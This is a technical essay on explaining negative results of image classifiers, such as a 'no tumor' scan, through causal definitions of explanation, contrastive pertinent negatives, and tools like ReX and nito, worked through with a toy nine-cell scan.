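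Another 50 people filled in a blank between the two events with "before", "after" or "and also". They chose "before" on 78 percent of problems that named the cause first, and "after" on 79 percent of those that named the effect first. So people readily place a non-event in time, though some philosophers deny that it has a place in time. Khemlani and colleagues treat this as evidence against the force theory, which has no way to represent time.

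The third experiment is more relevant to explanation. Thirty-one people read eight statements such as "The absence of a particular preservative causes a substance to decay" and used menus to list what was possible if the statement was true. The results for omissions described as causes were:

| Possibility | Share of trials on which people listed it | Share on which they listed it first |
|---|---|---|
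| Preservative absent, substance decays | 85% | 48% |
| Preservative present, no decay | 69% | 26% |
| Preservative present, substance decays anyway | 47% | 26% |
| Preservative absent, no decay | 19% | 0% |

The first two rows should have been about equal if people automatically imagined the contrast, but they weren't. People also gave the first possibility faster than the second (14.6 seconds versus 18.5), though that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). The gap was wider for ordinary causes, where everyone listed the case in which cause and effect both occur, and listed it first.

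This does not refute the contrastive account of explanation, because understanding a causal claim is a different task from asking why something happened. But on nearly a third of trials, people did not list the case in which the missing thing is present and the effect does not occur, so someone who explains a result by an absence should probably describe that case.

The study does not address the many absences problem. The experimenters chose the omission each time, so participants never had to pick Clover's omission over the Queen's. The effects in their examples, a disease and a decayed substance, were also things that happened, so the study does not show how people reason when one absence explains another, as in "no tumor".

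### Actual causes and sufficient causes

Computer scientists have a more exact way to select which absences count as reasons. It starts from a definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed and Halpern revised in 2016. Chockler and Halpern apply this definition to image classifiers.

The definition needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that specify how some depend on others. A context u sets every value that comes from outside the model. For an image classifier, a context is one image, which determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the output O. The symbol φ stands for the result to explain, ¬φ means that it does not occur, and [X ← x]φ means that φ would hold if X were set to x, where X can be one or more variables.

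X = x is an actual cause of φ in the context u if:

- AC1: X = x and φ both hold in u.
- AC2: there are other values x′ such that [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where W is a set of other variables, possibly empty, and w are the values they actually have in u.
- AC3: no smaller part of X would do.

AC2 is the familiar test of whether the result would have changed, except that some other facts may be held fixed. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so the plain test does not count her throw as a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole without her throw. Her throw is therefore an actual cause, as most people would say.

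A sufficient cause has to guarantee the result. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in u if:

- SC1: X = x and φ both hold in u.
- SC2: at least one part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ in u, perhaps together with other variables.
- SC3: [X ← x]φ holds in every context u′ whatsoever.
- SC4: no smaller part of X meets these conditions.

In the all-dark scan, each of the nine dark cells is an actual cause of "nothing found", because brightening it would produce a finding. Only all nine together are a sufficient cause, because any cell left out could be bright.

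The reverse is true of an all-bright scan, which is the one-versus-all asymmetry in causal terms. Each bright cell is a sufficient cause of the finding, but the only actual cause is all nine cells together, because all nine would have to change to remove the finding.

### Explanation relative to a context set

An explanation, as Chockler and Halpern use the word, is also relative to a set K of contexts. K contains the situations that the person asking regards as possible. X = x explains φ relative to K if:

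- EX1, first part: in every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ.
- EX1, second part: [X ← x]φ holds in every context in K.
- EX2: no smaller part of X meets EX1.
- EX3: X = x and φ hold together in at least one context in K.

The second part of EX1 is SC3 with "every context whatsoever" cut down to "every context in K", and that change does the selecting.

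Suppose first that K contains all 512 scans. The only explanation that guarantees "nothing found" is then that all nine cells are dark. If the explanation left out cell 7, it would also fit a scan in K with cell 7 bright.

Now suppose the questioner knows that only cells 4 and 5 can ever be bright. Numbering the cells row by row, these are the left and centre cells of the middle row. K shrinks to four scans: all dark, only 4 bright, only 5 bright, or both bright. Setting both cells to dark guarantees "nothing found" in all four scans, and setting just one of them does not, so the explanation is that cells 4 and 5 are dark.

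Cell 1 is still an actual cause of the result in the smaller K, because AC2 concerns only what would happen if somebody set cell 1 to bright, and the classifier would then report a finding. The explanation omits the cell because the questioner has already ruled out that it is bright. The same applies to the milk. If K contains no situation in which the Queen puts milk away, Clover's omission is the whole explanation. If K does contain one, the explanation has to mention the Queen too. So the definition is as permissive about causes as Lewis was, and K determines which of them the explanation has to mention.

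The questioner may still learn nothing new from these explanations. For an explanation to be nontrivial, *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) also requires K to contain a context where φ holds but X = x does not. Neither explanation above meets this condition, because in both versions of K the output is "nothing found" only when the cells named in the explanation are dark. Anyone who knows the rule and the output could therefore have worked out the explanation.

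Halpern and Pass note that a context can also encode uncertainty about the model itself. Suppose a questioner does not know the rule and thinks the classifier might need two bright cells for a finding. K then includes a scan with one bright cell and the result "nothing found". Learning that all nine cells are dark rules out that scan, so the explanation is nontrivial for her. Most people who ask about a black box also do not know its rule.

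### Rare findings

EX1 must hold across all of K, which is seldom the case for a real classifier. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a partial explanation with "goodness" (α, β), for use when the contexts in K have probabilities. Setting X to x must yield φ with probability at least β. Among contexts where X = x and φ both hold, some part of X = x must belong to an actual cause with probability at least α.

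The absence of a tumor is hard to explain because tumors are rare. Chockler and Halpern put a person's lifetime chance of developing a brain tumor below 1 percent. If the probabilities come from the general population, almost any change to an image leaves the output at "no tumor", so a single pixel can score highly on both α and β. They admit that one pixel "does not seem like a good explanation" of a clear scan.

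To fix this, they propose taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, and setting α and β very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all of the most likely tumor sites.

The nine-cell scan shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose each cell is bright independently of the others. If the named cells are dark and the output is "nothing found", all nine cells must be dark, and each is an actual cause. α is therefore always 1, and only β matters.

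| Chance that a cell is bright | Required β | What explains "nothing found" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every cell | 0.99 | Any one dark cell, so there are nine rival explanations |
| 0.1 for every cell | 0.99 | All nine dark cells |
| 0.3 for cells 4 and 5, 0.001 for the others | 0.99 | Cells 4 and 5 |
| 0.3 for cells 4 and 5, 0.001 for the others | 0.6 | Cell 4 alone, or cell 5 alone |
| 0.3 for cells 4 and 5, 0.001 for the others | 0.4 | Any one dark cell |

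The first row shows the single-pixel problem. Findings occur in just under 1 percent of scans, and darkening any one cell leaves a 99.2 percent chance of "nothing found". The third row is the attractive one because it gives the same answer as the four-scan K without requiring the assumption that the other cells can never be bright.

The last two rows concern another suggestion from Chockler and Halpern, that one can focus an explanation on the most suspicious regions "by making β sufficiently small". This works when β is 0.6 but fails at 0.4, because 48.7 percent of all scans come out as "nothing found" anyway, so a cell that nobody suspects qualifies as easily as cell 4. The suggestion also conflicts with the demand that β be very close to 1. Their alternative, restricting K by painting every unsuspicious region a neutral colour, avoids the conflict but requires somebody to say which regions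 are suspicious.

### "Essentially without change"

Chockler and Halpern claim that Halpern's definition covers explanations of absence "essentially without change". This holds for the conditions themselves, since EX1 to EX3 apply to "nothing found" exactly as they apply to "a finding" and give sensible answers on the nine-cell scan. But the inputs to these conditions (the probabilities, the thresholds and K) all change.

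In the same paper, Chockler and Halpern also concede that no existing tool for image classifiers could output such an explanation. Checking the definition exactly is infeasible for all but very small images, so tools rank the pixels by apparent importance and add them in that order until the chosen set fixes the output. The search soon stops for a "tumor" result, because the bright region comes first. But there is no obvious ranking for "no tumor", since a tumor could be anywhere in the brain and every pixel matters equally. Chockler and Halpern left a full algorithm to ongoing work, which continues in later tools such as ReX and nito.

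A ranking matters most when a short explanation exists and is easy to miss. Suppose the classifier reports a finding only if some two-by-two block of cells is bright. All four such blocks include the centre, so "the centre is dark" guarantees "nothing found" by itself. "The four corners are dark" also guarantees it, because each block contains a different corner, but three dark corners would leave one block that could still be bright. Both are explanations relative to all 512 scans. A tool that started from the corners would return four cells when one is enough.

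Chockler and Halpern propose a larger version of this shortcut for scans. If the size of the smallest possible tumor is known, one can pick out a "net" of clearly tumor-free pixels across the image, spaced too closely for a tumor to fit between them. On magnetic resonance images, where tumors look light, a grid of small dark grey patches would work. They add that the shortcut would not explain why a picture contains no cat, because cats come in so many colours that no colour rules one out.

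So the claim and the admission are compatible, but the claim is weaker than a clinician might assume. The definition establishes what would count as an explanation of "no tumor" but doesn't provide a way to find that explanation.

### Features that affect one another

Chockler and Halpern assume, as earlier work did, that no pixel influences another. They acknowledge that this is generally untrue, since the pixels below a cat's ear should show an eye. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, proves that under this assumption several quite different notions of sufficient explanation and of cause become the same. The nine-cell scan therefore cannot show how they differ.

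In his loan example, a lender approves an application if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores 200,000, so the lender refuses her. If her savings stay the same, she needs an income of just over 100,000. But in this example her savings rise by 3 for every extra 10 she earns, so an income of just over 85,000 would be enough.

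Both answers explain the refusal, but either could mislead her. If she hears only the lower figure, she may spend her savings and find the lender refuses her again. Beckers concludes that an explanation should state which variables must be left alone for it to remain valid.

### Causes that contain a "not"

In the Halpern-Pearl definition, the effect can be any combination of statements using "and", "or" and "not", but the cause has to be a list of variables with their actual values. Halpern and Pass remove that restriction. In their version, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold: (1) A and B are both true, (2) there is some true statement C such that B would have been false had A been false and C still true, and (3) no weaker statement than A meets the first two conditions. A can now contain "not" and "or", and both A and B can contain claims about what somebody believes.

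The newer definition has an advantage when cells can also be grey and only bright ones produce a finding. Under the older definition, the cause can only be the cell's actual shade, as in "cell 5 is dark", even though a grey cell would have led to the same output. The newer one also allows "cell 5 is not bright" as a cause, which is closer to what a person would say and refers directly to the absence.

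There is a drawback, which Halpern and Pass illustrate with a failure to act. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away and the bomb explodes. By the older definition, his running away is a cause because he could have prevented the explosion by entering the right code. By the new one, if C can only be a plain list of facts without "or" or "not", the answer depends on what Bob would have entered had he stayed. His leaving is a cause if he knew the code, but not otherwise.

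That seems right for a 100-digit code, but Halpern and Pass think the older verdict is arguably better for a one-digit code. The verdict also depends on which statements may serve as C, so the explainer has to choose those as well as K. If any statement with an "or" is allowed, everything true becomes a cause of everything else that is true, and the definition is useless.

### Who chooses the context set

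Halpern and Pass describe K as the set of contexts that an agent considers possible, and here the agent is the person asking for the explanation. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Gärdenfors, someone who asks why Mr. Johansson has lung cancer learns nothing from hearing that he worked with asbestos for years if she already knew that.

In practice the clinician cannot specify K. She may know where tumors tend to grow, but she can't write down a probability for every possible brain image. All the fixes that Chockler and Halpern propose require the explanation tool's developer to pick the patients that supply the probabilities, decide which regions to paint over, and set α and β. Those choices settle part of the clinician's question before she asks it. If K leaves out cell 7 and she is worried about cell 7, "cells 4 and 5 are dark" can be a correct explanation relative to K but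 not relative to what she considers possible.

If an explanation is meant to help someone understand the classifier, K also needs to allow for the classifier's possible mistakes. In an early version of their paper, Chockler and Halpern suggest that an explanation of why a seascape contains no cats can ignore the sea, because cats are not marine animals. But a classifier might still mistake a wave for a cat, so the explanation would need to include the sea. Similarly, K should not exclude bright specks in cell 1 just because no tumor grows there, if a scanner fault could produce a speck and the classifier would then report a finding.

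Choosing K is therefore mostly up to the explainer, who should at least disclose the choice. "Cells 4 and 5 are dark, and I have assumed that no other cell could be bright" is longer than the explanation alone, but it gives the clinician an assumption she can dispute. She can also check it without determining where tumors grow, by brightening one of the other cells and rerunning the classifier.

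## Naming the missing features that would have changed the class

A person can brighten a cell of the nine-cell scan and rerun the classifier, but a photograph has too many pixels to try by hand. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the contrastive explanations method, which automates the search. The method was the first widely known attempt to include missing features in explanations of neural networks.

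Each explanation has two parts, whose names come from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features in the input that is enough for the network to predict the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features missing from the input that would change the predicted class if added. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The doctor diagnoses flu because the patient has no chills or sputum, and these missing symptoms are the pertinent negatives.

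Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" a little more broadly. In a heart attack example from the scoring guide for medical reasoning in *MedCEG* (2025), the absence of leg swelling and of pain on breathing makes a blood clot in the lung less likely. A doctor would mention both absences, since each counts against the rival diagnosis. The method names only the smallest set of missing features that would change the output. If chills alone would turn the network's "flu" into "pneumonia", the pertinent negative is chills, and the explanation leaves out the sputum.

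A pertinent negative also differs from a feature with a negative attribution score. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the output back through the network's layers, to a handwritten 4. A small curve at the upper left got a negative score, meaning that its presence counts against "4", whereas a pertinent negative is a feature whose absence from the image counts in favour of "4".

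### How the search works

Let x be the input and δ the addition. The method looks for the δ that minimizes

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where δ may only add to the input.

The first term, f, makes the class change. If s₀ is the network's score for the original class and s₁ is its highest score for any other class, both computed on x + δ, then f is s₀ − s₁, but never less than −κ. It falls as s₁ rises relative to s₀, and stops falling once s₁ − s₀ reaches κ, which is set to zero or more. The search can settle on any other class, so the user does not choose the foil.

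The next two terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁, the sum of the changes, pushes small changes to exactly zero, which leaves fewer features in the explanation. ‖δ‖₂², the sum of the squared changes, penalizes large changes to any one feature.

The last term is meant to keep the result realistic. AE is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. If it was trained on real digits, it reconstructs a digit well and a random speckle badly, so the reconstruction error roughly measures how unlike a digit x + δ is. If no good autoencoder is available, the developer sets γ to zero, which removes the term.

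The search starts with no addition. Each step adjusts δ in the direction that lowers the total, shrinks every change by a small amount, and cancels any change that would remove something. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c, starting at 0.1 and multiplying c by ten whenever the class did not change. The method keeps the smallest addition that changed the class.

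A similar search finds the pertinent positive. In this search, δ may contain only what is already in the input, and the network must classify δ by itself the same way it classified the full input.

### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.4 percent of the test images correctly. For a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5. Other additions turned a 4 into a 9, a 7 into a 9 and a 0 into an 8. The autoencoder made these additions thicker and easier to recognize. Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the pictures with those from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, neither of which marks missing strokes. However, they based the comparison on their own reading of selected examples.

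The second experiment is closer to practical use. A team had labelled millions of invoices, a year's worth from a large corporation, as low, medium or high risk. The features were warning signs and reassuring facts, such as whether the vendor was on a list of forbidden parties or had registered with the company. A three-layer network reached 91.6 percent accuracy. Experts then judged the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level.

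| Method | Experts accepted what was present as a reason | Experts accepted what was absent as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations method | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 88.2% | no comparable output |
| LIME | 86.6% | no comparable output |

The differences in the middle column amount to one or two invoices. The 94.7 percent figure has no baseline. It measures whether experts found the reasons suitable, and they could also find a plausible but wrong explanation suitable.

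The 15 low-risk invoices are the paper's closest examples of a system finding nothing. In one, the vendor had registered with the company and had a business identification number. The pertinent negative was a location in a country with a reputation for corruption. The expert agreed that such a location would have raised the risk, since the amount was already high. So the method can explain why the system did not flag an invoice, though it gives only the nearest of many possible triggers. The paper does not report the experts' verdicts on low-risk invoices separately.

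The third experiment used brain recordings from 147 people with a diagnosis of autism and 146 without. Each person's data was a table of the strength of the connections between 200 brain regions. The network classed five of the people examined as autistic, and in all five the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a group of regions that is most active at rest. In the five it classed as typical, they involved the visual network. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier research on autism.

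That agreement is weak evidence for the explanations. The classifier was right only about 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It also had a single layer, so it was little more than a weighted sum of the connections. With a weighted sum, the smallest additions that would change the class are largely the same for everyone in that class. The five subjects' explanations may therefore match only because they all come from the same set of weights.

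Across all three datasets, every pertinent negative changed the class when the researchers added it to the input. But the method keeps only additions that change the class, so this result shows that the search always found such an addition, not that the addition was a good explanation.

### A counterfactual that may only add

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, show that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, because x + δ is the changed input x′. Their version also lets δ be negative, so it can remove features, while the original method can only add them. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) differs from both and describes pertinent negatives as features that a model treats as irrelevant. A reader who meets the term in a later paper should check whether removals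 are allowed.

The rule matters because it separates reasons based on missing features from reasons based on present ones. Hesse and colleagues point out that many counterfactual methods for images swap content between pictures, which deletes something while adding something else. If replacing a setter's snout with a spaniel's changes the class, nobody can tell whether the network relied on the setter's snout being there or on the spaniel's being missing. When a method only adds content, a change in class shows that the network relied on the added feature being missing.

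Because the method only searches for additions, it can't find the reasons for some negative results. In the earlier example, a bank did not flag a foreign card payment because the customer had announced a trip. The announcement was present, so only deleting it would reveal the reason. The method would instead return some other trigger, such as a casino payment, which would be true but irrelevant.

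Most of the published examples also explain positive results, such as why a digit is classified as a 3 or a scan as autistic. The digit already has most of the strokes of the alternative digit, which limits where the missing line can go, whereas an empty scan has no such features to narrow the search.

### One cell, or a faint haze

Suppose first that each cell of the all-dark scan can only be dark or bright. With β at 0.1, the value Dhurandhar and colleagues used, brightening k cells incurs a penalty of 0.1k + k, or 1.1k. Among the additions that change the class, brightening one cell has the lowest penalty, 1.1, so the nine-way tie remains and the method returns one of the nine.

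The published method also tries intermediate shades, and this can make the answer stranger. Take two classifiers. One reports a finding when the brightest cell reaches 0.5, and the other when the nine values add up to at least 0.5. They agree on all 512 scans that contain only dark and bright cells. Leaving out the autoencoder, the costs are:

| Addition | Cost | Changes the class under "brightest cell" | Changes the class under "total" |
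|---|---|---|---|
| One cell raised to 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5² = 0.30 | yes | yes |
| All nine cells raised to 0.056 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.056² ≈ 0.08 | no | yes |

Under the "total" rule, the pertinent negative is a faint haze over the whole scan. The haze has a lower squared penalty because nine small changes have a smaller sum of squares than one large change. The explanation is accurate about that classifier, but no more useful to a clinician than a faint speckle.

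Larger pertinent negatives are also easy to misread. Dhurandhar and colleagues phrase their explanations as "classified in class y because these features are absent". If the classifier needs a bright two-by-two block, the pertinent negative is four cells, say 1, 2, 4 and 5. But the scan would still be classified as "nothing found" if three of them were bright. The search establishes only that the four cells are not all bright, not that each has to be dark. It also omits the simplest reason, which is that a dark centre rules out every block.

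### What "absent" means for a pixel

Adding a feature requires a value that means "nothing here". In images of handwritten digits, the background is black, so a black pixel contains no ink and a lighter one contains some. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using the most common pixel value to mean "no signal".

Hesse and colleagues object that a black pixel in a photograph can be part of a dog's nose. If changing that pixel alters the class, the network may have been responding to the presence of black or to the absence of something else. A related difficulty is that photographs have no empty space, so adding a feature, such as a second snout, also removes whatever it covers.

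A year later, several of the original researchers took up the problem in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They note that brightening an object's pixels against a light background makes the object fade, although the old definition counts this as adding something. They instead define addition through concepts. For photographs of faces, they trained detectors for 11 attributes, such as heavy makeup, a fringe and high cheekbones. An addition may raise these detectors' scores but should not lower them, and a generative network produces the altered face so that it looks real.

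Some of the results are negative explanations in the full sense. The classifier labelled one face "not smiling" because it lacked high cheekbones. A second dataset, of skin lesions, had no labelled attributes, so the researchers used properties that another network had learned, such as size, roundness and darkness. The classifier called one lesion a benign keratosis because it was not darker. If it had been darker, the classifier would have called it melanoma. These explanations answer "why not?" well, though in each case there was a face or a lesion to start from.

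The method has two weaknesses that a user can easily overlook. It penalizes removals but doesn't prevent them, so the search sometimes removes features anyway. In one example, the altered face had lost its fringe, so the explanation of "female" cited a fringe that was present in the original. The explanation can also include only concepts that have a detector. If the classifier relies on something else that tends to accompany makeup, the explanation will still be "no makeup". Kelly and colleagues object more broadly that using generative networks in this role explains one black box with another, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is responsible for the change.

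Luss and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate explanations of the face classifier. Participants rated pertinent negatives slightly higher than pertinent positives, LIME and another heat-map method. But they received the pertinent negatives in words and the others as highlighted pixels, so they may have preferred the words.

### What "absent" means in a table

Zero is a poor way to represent "absent" when the features are age, income or blood pressure. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a base value for each feature. Preferably the user supplies these values. Otherwise, the method uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. An addition is then any change that does not move a feature closer to its base value. The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, and tests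 small random changes to estimate which direction is an improvement.

The researchers compared the new method with LIME on five datasets. LIME does not produce pertinent negatives, so they built substitutes from its scores by resetting the features that supported the prediction. Those substitutes changed the class in 9 to 49 percent of cases. The new method's rate was 100 percent, but that method again keeps only successes. The expert ratings are more informative, though each field had only one expert. A finance specialist, who did not know which method had produced each explanation, accepted 39 of 50 pertinent negatives from the new method and 15 of 50 from LIME. A neuroscientist judging predictions about smells accepted 40 from the new method and 18 from LIME.

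Base values fit some features badly. Suppose a lender with a minimum income of £35,000 refuses an applicant who earns £30,000, and the base value is the median applicant's income of £40,000. Her income is £10,000 from the base value and the method cannot move it closer, so it can lower her income or raise it to £50,000 or more, but it cannot return £35,000. The explanation would overstate the income she needs by £15,000. A base value of zero avoids this problem. Similarly, if each cell of the nine-cell scan is usually bright, "dark" is already as far from the base value as a cell can be, so the all-dark scan has no pertinent negative.

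### Realistic additions

The autoencoder in the original method did little to make the result look like its new class. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) applied the same formula to a handwritten 5, without the rule against removals, and got an image that the network classified as a 3 but that still looked like a 5. The autoencoder had learned what digits look like in general, so it did not heavily penalize a slightly altered 5. They added a term that pulls the result towards a typical member of the new class, computed by averaging nearby examples. The changes became larger and the new digit easier to recognize.

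Negative results probably make this worse. When findings are rare, an autoencoder is trained on few of them and may reconstruct them badly. The realism term then penalizes the additions that would create a realistic finding.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) similarly criticizes contrastive explanations of this kind because they need not resemble anything in the training data. It instead uses the nearest training example from another class. That example is real, but it may differ from the input in many ways, including by lacking features the input has.

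*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) applies the original method to predictions of student success and converts each pertinent negative into importance scores between 0 and 1. The scores make methods easier to compare, but a student cannot learn from them whether to do more or less of something. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reverses the idea of naming missing features by defining a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the class. This works for a picture with concepts to erase, but it would return nothing for the all-dark scan.

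### When to use the method, and signs of failure

The method works best when every feature has an obvious "off" state and the rival class is close. The invoices met both conditions, because a warning sign either applies or doesn't and almost any combination can occur. Dhurandhar and colleagues expected pertinent negatives to help distinguish flu from pneumonia, but not a microwave from an airplane, because there would be too many of them. A clear scan can also have too many pertinent negatives.

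An empty pertinent positive is an early warning that several pertinent negatives may be tied. Artelt and Hammer note that it occurs when an input with every feature switched off gets the same class as the original, as with the all-dark scan. They suggest showing only the pertinent negative in that case, but ties are most likely then. To check for them, the user can forbid the features the search just returned and run it again. If the next answer requires about as much change to the input, there is no good basis for calling either one the reason.

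Changing the settings is also worthwhile, because Artelt and Hammer warn that the result can depend heavily on the penalties. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) offers another check, varying one attribute of a digit at a time to see whether the highlighted regions stay consistent. It is also worth trying other reasonable base values. If one gives a different explanation, the user should report which base value they used along with the answer.

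Someone who has not seen the new label should look at the altered input. If they still see the original class, as with the 5 that the network classified as a 3, the search has found a flaw in the classifier, and the case should go to an engineer. For versions that enforce the ban on removals with a penalty, the user should also compare the concept scores before and after the change, since any drop in a score is a removal.

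Finally, if the search returns nothing, some addition might still change the class. The original nine-cell rule, for example, outputs only 0 or 1, so brightening a cell slightly does not change the output. The search then has no direction to follow and stays at the all-dark scan, although brightening any cell fully would produce a finding.

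## Explaining a "no tumor" result on a medical scan

Some explanation tools cover parts of an image and rerun the classifier, so they need only the class, not a gradually changing score. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, ReX, based on Halpern's definition of explanation.

ReX explains a class by finding a small set of pixels whose values are enough for the classifier to output that class when every other pixel is set to a baseline value, usually 0. Chockler and Halpern note that this fits their definition when the context set K consists of the original image and partly covered copies of it. That choice of K suits a "tumor" result much better than a "no tumor" result.

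### How ReX explains a "tumor" result

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) give a simplified account of the procedure in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. ReX splits the image into four parts, covers every combination of them with the baseline value, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. A copy passes if the classifier still assigns it the original class. Parts that contribute to a pass receive causal responsibility, a number that measures how much they influenced the class. ReX then splits those parts further and tests again. It repeats the process from new random splits, 20 times by default, to build a map of responsibility over the image.

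To turn the map into an explanation, ReX ranks the pixels by responsibility. It then starts with an image filled with the baseline value and restores the original pixels in order of rank until the model predicts the original class again.

Suppose the nine-cell scan has a bright centre and dark is the baseline. If the first split separates the top row and the left column from the rest, the four parts contain one, two, two and four cells, with the centre in the largest. Covering or uncovering each part gives 16 combinations. Eight of them pass, and the part with the centre is uncovered in all eight, while each of the other parts is uncovered in only four. The next split narrows the search within that part. The centre ranks highest, and restoring it alone brings back the finding.

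In tests by Chockler and colleagues on real photographs, the explanations averaged 3 to 5 percent of the image. They are always enough to reproduce the class against the chosen baseline, but may contain some unnecessary pixels. They also depend heavily on the classifier. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake ran ReX on 15 image classifiers and found average sizes from about 5 percent to 25 percent of the image. For one photograph of a seashell, one network relied on a completely different region from the others.

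ReX also does fairly well on brain scans that contain tumors. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) found most black-box tools unsuitable for explaining a brain tumor classifier, but ReX performed as well as Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internal layers. *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) later measured how far each explanation overlapped with the tumor, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). ReX averaged 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.33, and the scores varied widely between images. This test cannot be run on negative results, because a clear scan has no tumor.

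### Why the ranking fails for "no tumor"

Covering a cell of the all-dark scan with the dark baseline changes nothing. All 16 copies pass, and every part is uncovered in exactly half of them, so no cell ranks above any other. The final step doesn't need a ranking. An image that contains only the baseline value already gets the result "nothing found", so the smallest sufficient set of pixels is the empty set.

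With a bright baseline, by contrast, covering any part of the scan makes the system report a tumor. Only the copy with nothing covered keeps the "no tumor" result, so the explanation has to include all nine cells.

| Scan | Baseline | Copies that keep the class | Smallest set that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre bright | Dark | 8 of 16 | The centre |
| Centre bright | Bright | 16 of 16 | None needed |
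| All dark | Dark | 16 of 16 | None needed |
| All dark | Bright | 1 of 16 | All nine cells |

The user can fix the bad result in the second row by choosing the other baseline. For the all-dark scan, neither baseline gives a useful answer, because of the choice of K. If K contains only partly covered copies of a clear scan, and the covering doesn't look like a tumor to the classifier, then no scan in K has a tumor and the explanation has nothing to rule out.

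ReX can also compute a "complete" explanation, a set of pixels that is enough to produce the class and whose removal changes the class, but this does not help either. With the dark baseline, no set qualifies, because covering cells never changes the result. With the bright baseline, the explanation is again all nine cells.

### A template made before the scan arrives

Kelly and colleagues' 2025 tool, nito, explains a negative scan without ranking its pixels. It computes an explanation template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, so for each new negative scan it only has to project the template onto the image. According to the ReX documentation, the algorithm uses ReX explanations. Explanations from scans that do contain tumors would be a natural choice, since they record which pixels the classifier relied on when it found one.

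The definition behind nito comes from the same theory of actual causes. The tool treats the classifier as a black box, so it can work with proprietary products. Kelly and colleagues tried it on several medical datasets to show that it is useful for classifying solid tumors, which are masses of tissue, unlike blood cancers. They acknowledge that the implementation differs from the theory and that solid tumors add their own complications.

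The "net" of tumor-free pixels that Chockler and Halpern proposed shows how a pattern chosen in advance can explain an absence. In a larger toy scan, with seven rows and seven columns, a classifier reports a finding if all four cells of any two-by-two block are bright. Each of the 36 possible blocks contains exactly one of the nine cells where row 2, 4 or 6 crosses column 2, 4 or 6. If those nine cells are dark, the classifier returns "nothing found" whatever the other 40 contain. No smaller set would guarantee this, because the scan has room for nine blocks that don't overlap, and each must contain a dark cell.

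Anyone who knows the rule can work out this net without seeing a scan, but the net doesn't fit every negative scan. Suppose every cell is dark except the one in row 4, column 4. The result is still "nothing found", but that cell is part of the net, so the net no longer guarantees the result. Two other dark cells can replace it, such as those directly above and below, which brings the explanation to ten cells.

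Any method that relies on a fixed template needs a way to handle such mismatches. They are likely to matter in practice, because clinicians have more reason to ask about a scan with something odd in it than about one that looks ordinary.

### What a radiologist would say instead

A radiologist would probably focus on the speck. She might say that it is only one cell wide, that the cells above and below it are dark, and that a tumor would have to be larger. Her reasoning uses two of the ten cells in the explanation, and the other eight rule out tumors in places where nobody suspected one.

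Chockler and Halpern think their definition captures how an expert would explain a "no tumor" result. The expert might point at some pixels and say "there's no way that those pixels can form part of a tumor", which corresponds to the requirement that the named pixels guarantee the result. She might also point out which pixels would have to be different for there to be a tumor, which corresponds to the requirement that they belong to an actual cause. She would do this for a few regions.

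The comparison represents the definition fairly, but someone still has to find the suspicious regions. A radiologist finds them by looking at the individual patient's scan. A template comes from the classifier and the dataset, so two patients with clear scans get the same template, and only the pixel values under it differ. The template can show that the usual places are clear, which does answer "why no tumor?", but there is no obvious way to use it to identify the place that nearly changed the result.

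Radiologists also explain what a suspicious spot is. Once a colleague knows that a bright dot is a blood vessel seen end-on, they need no further explanation of why it isn't a tumor. A list of pixels doesn't convey this. But the classifier may not represent blood vessels at all, so giving the radiologist's reason as the classifier's would sound better but could be false.

### Changing a healthy scan until the class changes

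In a later paper, Kelly and colleagues, a larger team that included everyone who wrote the nito paper, describe a different approach. They write that explanations based on masking can be applied to negative results but are "less insightful" for them, because masking serves to locate a tumor and the classifier found none. They use counterfactual images instead. Their method works only in the healthy-to-diseased direction. It alters an image that the classifier called negative until the result is positive.

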